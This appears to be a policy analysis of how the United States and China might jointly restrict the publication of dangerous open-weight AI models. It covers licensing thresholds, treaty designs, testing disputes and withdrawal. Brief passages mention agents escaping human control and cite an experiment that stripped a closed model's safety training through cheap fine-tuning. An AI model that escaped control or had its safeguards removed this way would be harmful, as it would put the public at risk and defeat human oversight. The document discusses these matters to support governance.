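The draft seems stricter about private sales, takeovers and deployment on foreign clouds than about open releases, and neither reading explains this very well. A government mainly afraid of terrorists would be strictest about open releases, since they are the easiest way for a terrorist to get the weights. A government mainly protecting trade secrets would also worry about them, since they give every competitor the model. Beijing apparently still values the worldwide use of Chinese models more than it fears the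 consequences of releasing them, but wants the power to restrict releases later.

The ministry's decisions will be better evidence of the draft's purpose than its statements. If it blocked the release of a model that had scored well on tests of hacking or biology, while approving others of the same size, that would be considerable evidence that the purpose is safety. If it approved every open release but delayed licences for American buyers during a trade dispute, the draft would look much more like the controls on rare earths.

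### How far the reasons overlap

| Concern | Washington | Beijing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors using strong models for cyberattacks | Bessent's remarks in May | Commerce Ministry's remarks in October | Considerable |
| Agents that escape human control | Incident channel | Incident channel; Xi's remarks in July and November | Considerable |
| Biological weapons | Not in the reported remarks of Bessent or Trump | Not among the dangers the ministry named, though the draft has a separate entry on pathogen technology | Unclear |
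| Theft and distillation | Accuses Chinese firms | Wants penalties for copying Chinese models | Similar complaints, partly against each other |
| The lead in AI | Keep it | Close the gap | None |
| Open models in other countries | Should be American | Should be Chinese | None |

The first two rows support the third step of the argument by precedent, that both governments fear what others might do with capable models. The third row is a gap because officials on both sides have talked far more about hacking than about contagious disease, the danger that would most clearly harm both countries. They may have discussed disease in private, and Daily Sabah names help with bioweapons among the risks of shared concern.

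The two governments disagree even about who is to blame for cyberattacks. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent claimed on CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, which he called dangerous (Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). This is an exaggeration, since hackers have misused American models too. He proposed keeping American laboratories ahead and, in the reported remarks, did not ask Beijing to stop its firms from publishing their models.

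The ministry's wording is also broader than it first appears, because "malicious entities", listed alongside non-state actors, could include a foreign intelligence service or a hostile company. Cui told Global Times that he suspects the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent's remarks in May and November give him some reason to think so.

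In June Washington cut off foreign access to closed models on American servers, and its August framework leaves released open models alone. China's draft rules would require licences for model weights but leave online services alone. Each government has so far dealt mainly with what its own leading firms sell, and neither approach yet stops a capable model from being published. If the United States asked China to restrain open releases, it would be asking for something it does not require of American developers. China's draft would at least give Beijing the legal means to agree.

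## Forms that a joint arrangement could take

Neither government has published a plan for a joint rule on open weights, but nonproliferation regimes suggest four forms it could take. All four need a threshold for which models are covered. The natural choice would be a score on tests of weapons-relevant capability, since a model's size is a poor guide to what a terrorist could do with it.

| | Shared control list | Parallel pledges | Security Council resolution | Treaty ban on transfer |
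|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from | Nuclear Suppliers Group | China's adherence to the missile guidelines | Resolution 1540 | Article III of the biological convention |
| Who decides | Each government on its own licences; both on changes to the list | Each government alone | The Council sets the duty; each state writes its own law | The parties jointly write the ban; each applies it at home |
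| What officials measure | The model's score on an agreed test | The model's score on each country's own test | Whether states have laws and enforce them | Whether a model above the threshold has left its developer |
| How a breach shows | A listed model appears without notice | A model above the threshold appears | A release, or a missing law | A release; a private transfer may never show |
| What the United States gives up | Its firms' freedom to publish without a licence | The same, on its own terms | Its opposition to global AI rules | Some sharing of closed weights with allies |
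| What China gives up | Part of its open-weight strategy | The same, on its own terms | Some goodwill among developing countries | Private deals abroad as well as releases |
| What would break it | Disputed scores, favours to national firms, a holdout | A trade dispute or a new president | A veto, or weak enforcement | Secret transfers, or withdrawal |

Under a shared control list, each government would require its firms to get a licence before publishing a model that reached the agreed score. No joint body would rule on individual models. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works similarly, but its members notify one another only after refusing a sale. A release has no buyer to warn about, so each government would have to notify the other before approving one. If one government refused a licence, the other would also learn that a model of that strength existed, and it could agree not to let its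 own firms publish an equal one.

Parallel pledges would be simpler to administer, because each government would announce the same threshold and apply it through its own law, without notifying the other or waiting for a reply. The two governments have already come close to a joint statement on the subject. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that on 23 July all 21 APEC economies signed a text in Chengdu backing open-source models with "strong security assurance". That phrase sets no measurable standard, so a pledge with a numerical threshold would go considerably further.

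Such a pledge would be easy to abandon. War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal on security policy, compares the official AI dialogue with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy between rivals. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that one of these measures called for. The article adds that a departure from expected behaviour can at least give early warning. With open weights, the warning would come too late for the model already released and could help only with later ones.

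A Security Council resolution would apply to every UN member at once, including countries whose firms cannot yet train a strong model. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so Britain, France and Russia would have to accept it too. The Council would probably leave the details to national law, as it did with Resolution 1540 in 2004, so two countries could set very different thresholds under the same resolution. A committee monitoring the resolution could ask a government about a release but could not stop the release.

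A treaty could copy the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever". The parties would keep their own models, however, much as the five nuclear states under the NPT keep their weapons but promise not to hand them over. The ban would also cover private deals, so a Chinese firm could no longer install a model above the threshold on a foreign company's servers, and an American firm could not place one in an ally's data centre without an exception. Each exception would make prohibited transfers easier to disguise. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty.

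### A model just over the line

Suppose the two governments have adopted the shared control list and require a licence for any model that solves at least 60 percent of 200 laboratory problems, such as working out why a cell culture died. In March 2027 a Chinese firm has a new open-weight model ready. The scores in this example are invented.

1. The firm tests the model in the form it plans to publish. It scores 54 percent, partly because it refuses some of the problems. The firm then fine-tunes a copy on biology, as a determined user might, and the copy scores 62 percent. The agreement counts the higher score, so the firm needs a licence.
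2. The firm applies to China's Commerce Ministry, which asks a Chinese institute to repeat the test. The institute gets 61 percent.
3. The ministry notifies the US Commerce Department. It sends the scores, the method and the date on which the firm hopes to publish. The Americans have 30 days to reply, the same limit that the June executive order sets for testing American models.
4. American testers run their own problems on the model and get 67 percent. They advise against publication.
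5. The ministry decides. The American result does not bind it, but the ministry has to explain its decision, and it knows that Washington will be judging the next American model in the light of it.

If the Chinese ministry refuses a firm a licence to publish a model's weights, the firm can still sell access to the model through its own website, where it can monitor for dangerous requests. The US government also prevents American firms from publishing the weights of any model that scores as high. The refusal lasts until the two governments raise the threshold or a developer outside the agreement publishes an equally capable model.

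The ministry could instead delay the release. The firm would give the model to selected defenders, such as vaccine laboratories and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and publish it on a fixed date. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this "defender-first window" and points out that it gives defenders a head start only if they finish their work before the release date and before adversaries find an equivalent model elsewhere. Suppose that defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, and the window lasts *τ* years. If both rates stay constant, the chance that the defenders win is

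*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Commey's baseline value for *λ* is 0.95, so well-equipped adversaries need a little over a year on average. The table assumes defenders need six months on average, so *μ* is 2.

| Length of the window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 52% |
| 12 months | 64% |
| No release at all | 68% |

Each extension of the window adds less benefit than the last, because adversaries can use other routes throughout. On these figures, most of the benefit comes within the first year. The results depend heavily on *λ*, which nobody has measured for biology.

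Finally, the ministry could allow a restricted release. The firm might publish a smaller model, or one trained without the most sensitive biology texts, and offer the full version only online. Anthropic did something similar in June when it released Fable with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions on biology and hacking, but Anthropic could rely on those safeguards because Fable stayed on its own servers. The Chinese firm would have to fine-tune its reduced model and test it again, since a user might be able to restore what the firm had left out.

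### Disputes over the score

The two governments could disagree about the result at almost every step, and chance alone would leave room for argument. If the 200 problems are a sample of the many that testers might have chosen, a score of 62 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The testers would need more than 2,000 problems to distinguish 62 percent from 60 with the usual 95 percent confidence. The governments could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing in advance that the measured score counts, whatever its margin of error, or that any model scoring between 55 and 65 percent goes to a joint discussion.

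How hard each side tries would make a larger difference. In the example, fine-tuning raised the firm's score from 54 to 62, and a team with more time or better methods might raise it further. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that holds up when developers try to get around it. He therefore prefers to limit computing power, which is easier to verify, rather than what a model can do. But a limit on computing power has already proved a poor fit for Chinese models, which use relatively little of it.

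The governments might also refuse to show each other their test questions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that the American tests for hacking ability will be classified, because a public threshold could reveal what the government knows about attacks. Hard questions about pathogens would be at least as sensitive. If each side kept its questions secret, neither could check the other's results, and a firm that failed the American test could not challenge the result.

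Access to the model raises a similar problem. If the American testers receive a copy of the weights and the ministry then refuses a licence, the United States has a Chinese model that the firm may not release. If they test it on the firm's servers, the firm can see their questions. The problem is smaller than it would be for closed models, because the firm planned to release the weights anyway.

Both sides would also have commercial reasons to skew their test results, since delaying one country's open-weight models would send customers to the other's developers. Loke and Casper, in The Wire China, warn that either government may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. As a precaution, the two institutes could practise on models that are already public, testing the same file separately and comparing scores. If one institute scored a model 62 and the other 67, they could look for the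 cause without a release depending on the answer.

### Proposals that start small

Loke and Casper propose starting with a technical working group rather than a threshold. The group would meet regularly, take advice from the leading developers, and share concerns and good practice. If it went well, it could produce common standards for high-risk open-weight models and later red lines, meaning capabilities that no developer may release. They note that both countries have begun testing such models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined DeepSeek's, and a Chinese think tank with government ties has assessed 15 open models that write code.

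Open weights appeal to Loke and Casper because they are easy to check, but that is true only after publication. Checking a model before release requires the trust that Loke and Casper hope to avoid. Their proposal is therefore stronger as a way to agree on tests than as a way to decide on releases.

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, four of its participants write about terrorists and other non-state actors. Chan, who writes first, proposes common guidelines on what models may help with, so that criminals cannot practise "safety arbitrage" by moving to whichever country's models are less strict. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and to open an emergency line in case an attacker disguises an attack as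 the other country's work. Guidelines on model behaviour alone would do little about open weights, since users can remove the restrictions, so they would also have to cover what firms publish.

Qi Haotian, replying from the Chinese side, sets three conditions for cooperation: that it address specific dangers such as hacking and biological misuse, proceed in small steps, and leave room for economic development. Qi's examples of first steps include parallel safeguards on models' answers to chemical and biological questions, which fits an arrangement of parallel pledges. The condition on economic development is harder to reconcile with a limit on releases. Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of capability and would put more effort into strengthening institutions.

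According to Zheng Lefeng, the nuclear system kept weapons from terrorists in three ways. Controls on materials and technology made a bomb very hard to build. Treaties and export rules obliged governments to supervise companies and individuals on their territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists few places to operate. Zheng doubts that this system can be copied for AI, because models are cheap to use, easy to reproduce and mostly in private hands, so limits on quantities or materials would not work.

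The obligation on governments looks easier to transfer than the control of materials. A state can require a company to test a model before publishing it, even though it cannot control the copies afterwards. Zheng therefore wants Washington and Beijing to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations, through its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This would be slower and less binding than a Council resolution, but more countries would have a say in the result. Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings scholar who also replied to Chan, is more pessimistic. He expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories have no large, distinctive sites for inspectors to look for.

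### Draft agreements on frontier AI

Other authors have drafted agreements, although most of these would limit how developers train models rather than what they publish. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by a US–China Executive Council, to prevent an AI from escaping human control and wiping out humanity. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². It would also require anyone with more than 16 advanced chips to keep them in a monitored facility.

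Such an agreement would cover open weights as a side effect, because developers could not publish models they were not allowed to train. Both countries would give up far more than under a limit on publication. The training limit of 10²⁴ operations is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1, which is already public. A government that fears only terrorists would have little reason to accept this when a limit on publication would be enough. The proposal is more useful here for its estimates of how soon others would catch up. Scher and colleagues think that a Chinese firm would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if China paused too.

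The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a later timetable. Its Plan A, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, has the two countries agree in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The paper finds that such a pause weakens over time. Computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still, so anyone who cheats needs less and less time to reach the frontier. A limit on releases would weaken in the same way, though the danger would come as much from those outside the agreement as from cheats. The temptation to cheat should be smaller, however, because a government that publishes a forbidden model gives its rival a copy, while one that secretly breaks a training pause may gain a decisive lead.

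Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "release gate", at which regulators would authorise the riskiest models based on independent tests. Countries would have a reason to accept such rules because only those with a certified regulatory system could import the best chips. He noted that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Controlling chip exports therefore gives strong leverage over countries that want to train models, though less over China, which makes its own chips.

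China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a prize essay by a University of Kansas student, comes closest to the shared control list. Under its proposal, developers would test each model before release against jointly agreed benchmarks for three dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction. The American and Chinese testing bodies would together define terms such as "help". The essay argues that about two dozen laboratories make up the frontier in both countries, so governments can still summon the head of each one, which they never could with 50,000 exporters. The argument is persuasive for the largest models, at least while they remain expensive to train.

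### The case for leaving openness alone

In their Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue for keeping open-source policy out of the talks because they expect Beijing to treat any pressure on open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. They would still let experts discuss how to make open models safer. Red lines and limits on release might follow once the two sides have built some trust, but they oppose either side offering concessions in return for the other's restraint.

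Their advice suits the present mood, and parallel pledges could follow it, since each country would act for its own reasons. But an unconditional pledge has to be worth keeping even if the other country breaks its own. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is worthwhile whatever the other country does, but withholding a model may not be. If the other country publishes an equally capable model the next day, the first has lost customers without preventing anything. Some form of reciprocity therefore seems hard to avoid, even if the two governments never write it down.

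In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) separately proposes that, for the American market, a neutral body set safety standards and authorised auditors certify models against them. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to check that foreign open models were certified before hosting them. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. The hosting rule would give Washington some influence over Chinese releases without Beijing's agreement, but it would also push unapproved models onto hosts abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, from which Americans could still download them.

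Gomes's more basic objection is that restriction can reduce safety when people have no supervised alternative. Users turn to unofficial copies or unaudited providers, and officials see less of what those users do. He also doubts that closed models are much safer, citing an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's paid fine-tuning service. The company can, however, close that loophole afterwards.

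Commey's calculation helps to show when this objection holds. Suppose that a government withholds a model for a year, and that a user finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year. The chance that the user still has no substitute at the end of the year is e^(−*λ*), which is also the share of the model's full benefit that an immediate release would have added. At Commey's baseline rates, that share is 39 percent for well-equipped adversaries and 50 percent for ordinary defenders, so the restriction hurts hospitals and small firms more than it hurts a foreign intelligence service.

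But for opportunistic attackers with no other route to such a model, such as terrorist groups with little money, *λ* is close to zero and release gives them nearly the whole benefit. The arrangement would therefore hinder the people it is meant to stop more than it would hinder state hackers, provided that no one else publishes an equivalent. In Commey's simulations, the best policy changes with the assumptions about harm, defence and how many copies stay in circulation, so he does not conclude that either release or restriction is generally better.

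### Mistral and other holdouts

The French company Mistral is probably the best-known developer of open weights outside the United States and China. An agreement between those two countries would make it more profitable for Mistral to stay out. Customers who wanted to run a strong model on their own machines would have fewer to choose from, and Mistral could offer them the best one available.

France held a similar position among the nuclear suppliers in 1975, and it joined them only after they agreed to exempt existing contracts. A threshold that applied only to future models might be a comparable concession. France could accept one most easily before Mistral has a model above the threshold, because its government would not be giving up an existing product. The EU also has some of the necessary law. According to Gomes, its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations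 has high-impact capabilities, which places extra duties on the developer.

Washington and Beijing could each bring in partners, but they are recruiting them into separate groups. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI technology, promising to work together against theft and smuggling. Some signatories, such as South Korea and the Emirates, have developers that publish weights, and the group could use the declaration to discuss a common threshold. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

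China's own group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), all 29 founders come from the Global South, in which it includes Russia along with Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. A Chinese official said privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. France belongs to neither group. If each power recruited only its own partners, the most capable holdout might have no one to negotiate with.

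### What developing countries would ask for

Most members of WAICO cannot train a leading model, and they joined partly in the hope of getting one. When Xi announced the organisation, he promised to help the Global South close the gap in AI and to prevent a "new historical injustice". China has offered some 5,000 training places through bodies such as the African Union. Chatham House warns that limits on foreign downloads, which Beijing has reportedly discussed with its firms, would make Chinese models less appealing abroad.

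The claim to access rests partly on geography. Gomes cites a count by other researchers in which only 39 countries host public cloud centres and only 30 of these offer the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 centres with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without such centres can still download a small trained model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own languages, keeping its data at home and not depending on a foreign company's goodwill.

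A threshold based on weapons-relevant capability would not restrict these smaller models at first, since only the strongest models would reach it. But if small models keep improving and the threshold stays fixed, the kind of model that a ministry in Senegal can run on its own machines will eventually cross it. The limit would then cover the models that poorer countries use.

The AI counterpart of the nuclear bargain's civilian technology might be cheap access to hosted versions of the withheld models, or priority for defensive uses such as health and software repair. Hosted access is an imperfect substitute for the weights. MacCarthy thinks Washington's June order to Anthropic revealed an effective kill switch, which will make other countries wary of depending on American AI. A better offer might combine hosted access with a promise to publish the weights after a fixed time, so that countries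 without their own developers would eventually get the model.

### The agencies that would run it

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models mostly lack the power to stop a release, and those who have it don't know how to test models. CAISI has more experience testing leading models than any other American agency, but it only advises, and companies cooperate voluntarily. It has also been exposed to political pressure. In April the White House removed its new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

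| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test biological capability | CAISI | Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Test nuclear and radiological capability | National Nuclear Security Administration | No clear counterpart |
| Test hacking capability | National Security Agency, with CAISI | State-security and police institutes |
| License exports | Commerce Department | Commerce Ministry |
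| Approve AI services at home | No general power | Cyberspace Administration |

The shared control list could work with fewer agencies than most designs, since CAISI and the American export licensing office both belong to the Commerce Department. China's Commerce Ministry handles export licences but would need another body to test models. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes. The network does not test models itself, but some of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American Entity List, which would make its participation awkward. The ministry might also lose control of an important case, because more powerful bodies such as the National Development and Reform Commission can step in.

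Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither side wants such knowledge to reach third parties, whereas American accusations of Chinese spying complicate talks on hacking. The United States already has a relevant example of cooperation in the nuclear field. Since April 2024, its weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting, and the laboratories and Anthropic have together developed a filter for dangerous questions. Extending similar cooperation to China would mean sharing the testing method without the classified information behind it.

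The United States and China have been slow to set up even simple arrangements. VOA reported that in mid-November their channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents was not yet operating, and officials still relied on direct contact between senior figures. A system for giving notice of releases would need staff who respond within days every time a firm finishes a model.

### How either side could leave

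A government could leave a shared control list by changing its own regulations, just as the United States withdrew its January 2025 rule on AI weights. It could leave a pledge by announcing its exit or by quietly ceasing to comply. No country can withdraw from a Security Council resolution. Only another resolution can repeal it, so any permanent member could keep it in force by vetoing the repeal.

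Treaties usually let a party withdraw under set conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and name the extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Both parties had largely complied with the treaty, but it ended because of a threat from outside it. A strong model from a non-member could end an agreement on open weights in the same way. Finke thinks a non-member's approach to the frontier might even count, in treaty law, as a fundamental change of circumstances that justifies leaving an agreement with no exit clause.

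For an agreement that limits training, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the rules, and four months' notice for a party that wants to leave early. He chose four months because the fastest builders have taken that long to complete a leading data centre, so the other members could respond before an outsider caught up. Under an agreement on open weights, the notice period would be all the time defenders had left to prepare, because a departing government would already have its withheld models and could let firms publish them on the day it left. Four months is enough to repair a lot of software but not to make a vaccine. A longer period would protect people better but make both governments more reluctant to sign.

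The agreement could also reduce the need to withdraw by automatically lifting the limit for any level of capability that an outsider had already published. The abandoned American rule similarly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Neither side would then have to choose between keeping a useless restriction and publicly leaving the agreement. But the clause would reward a government that quietly helped a friendly outsider publish first.
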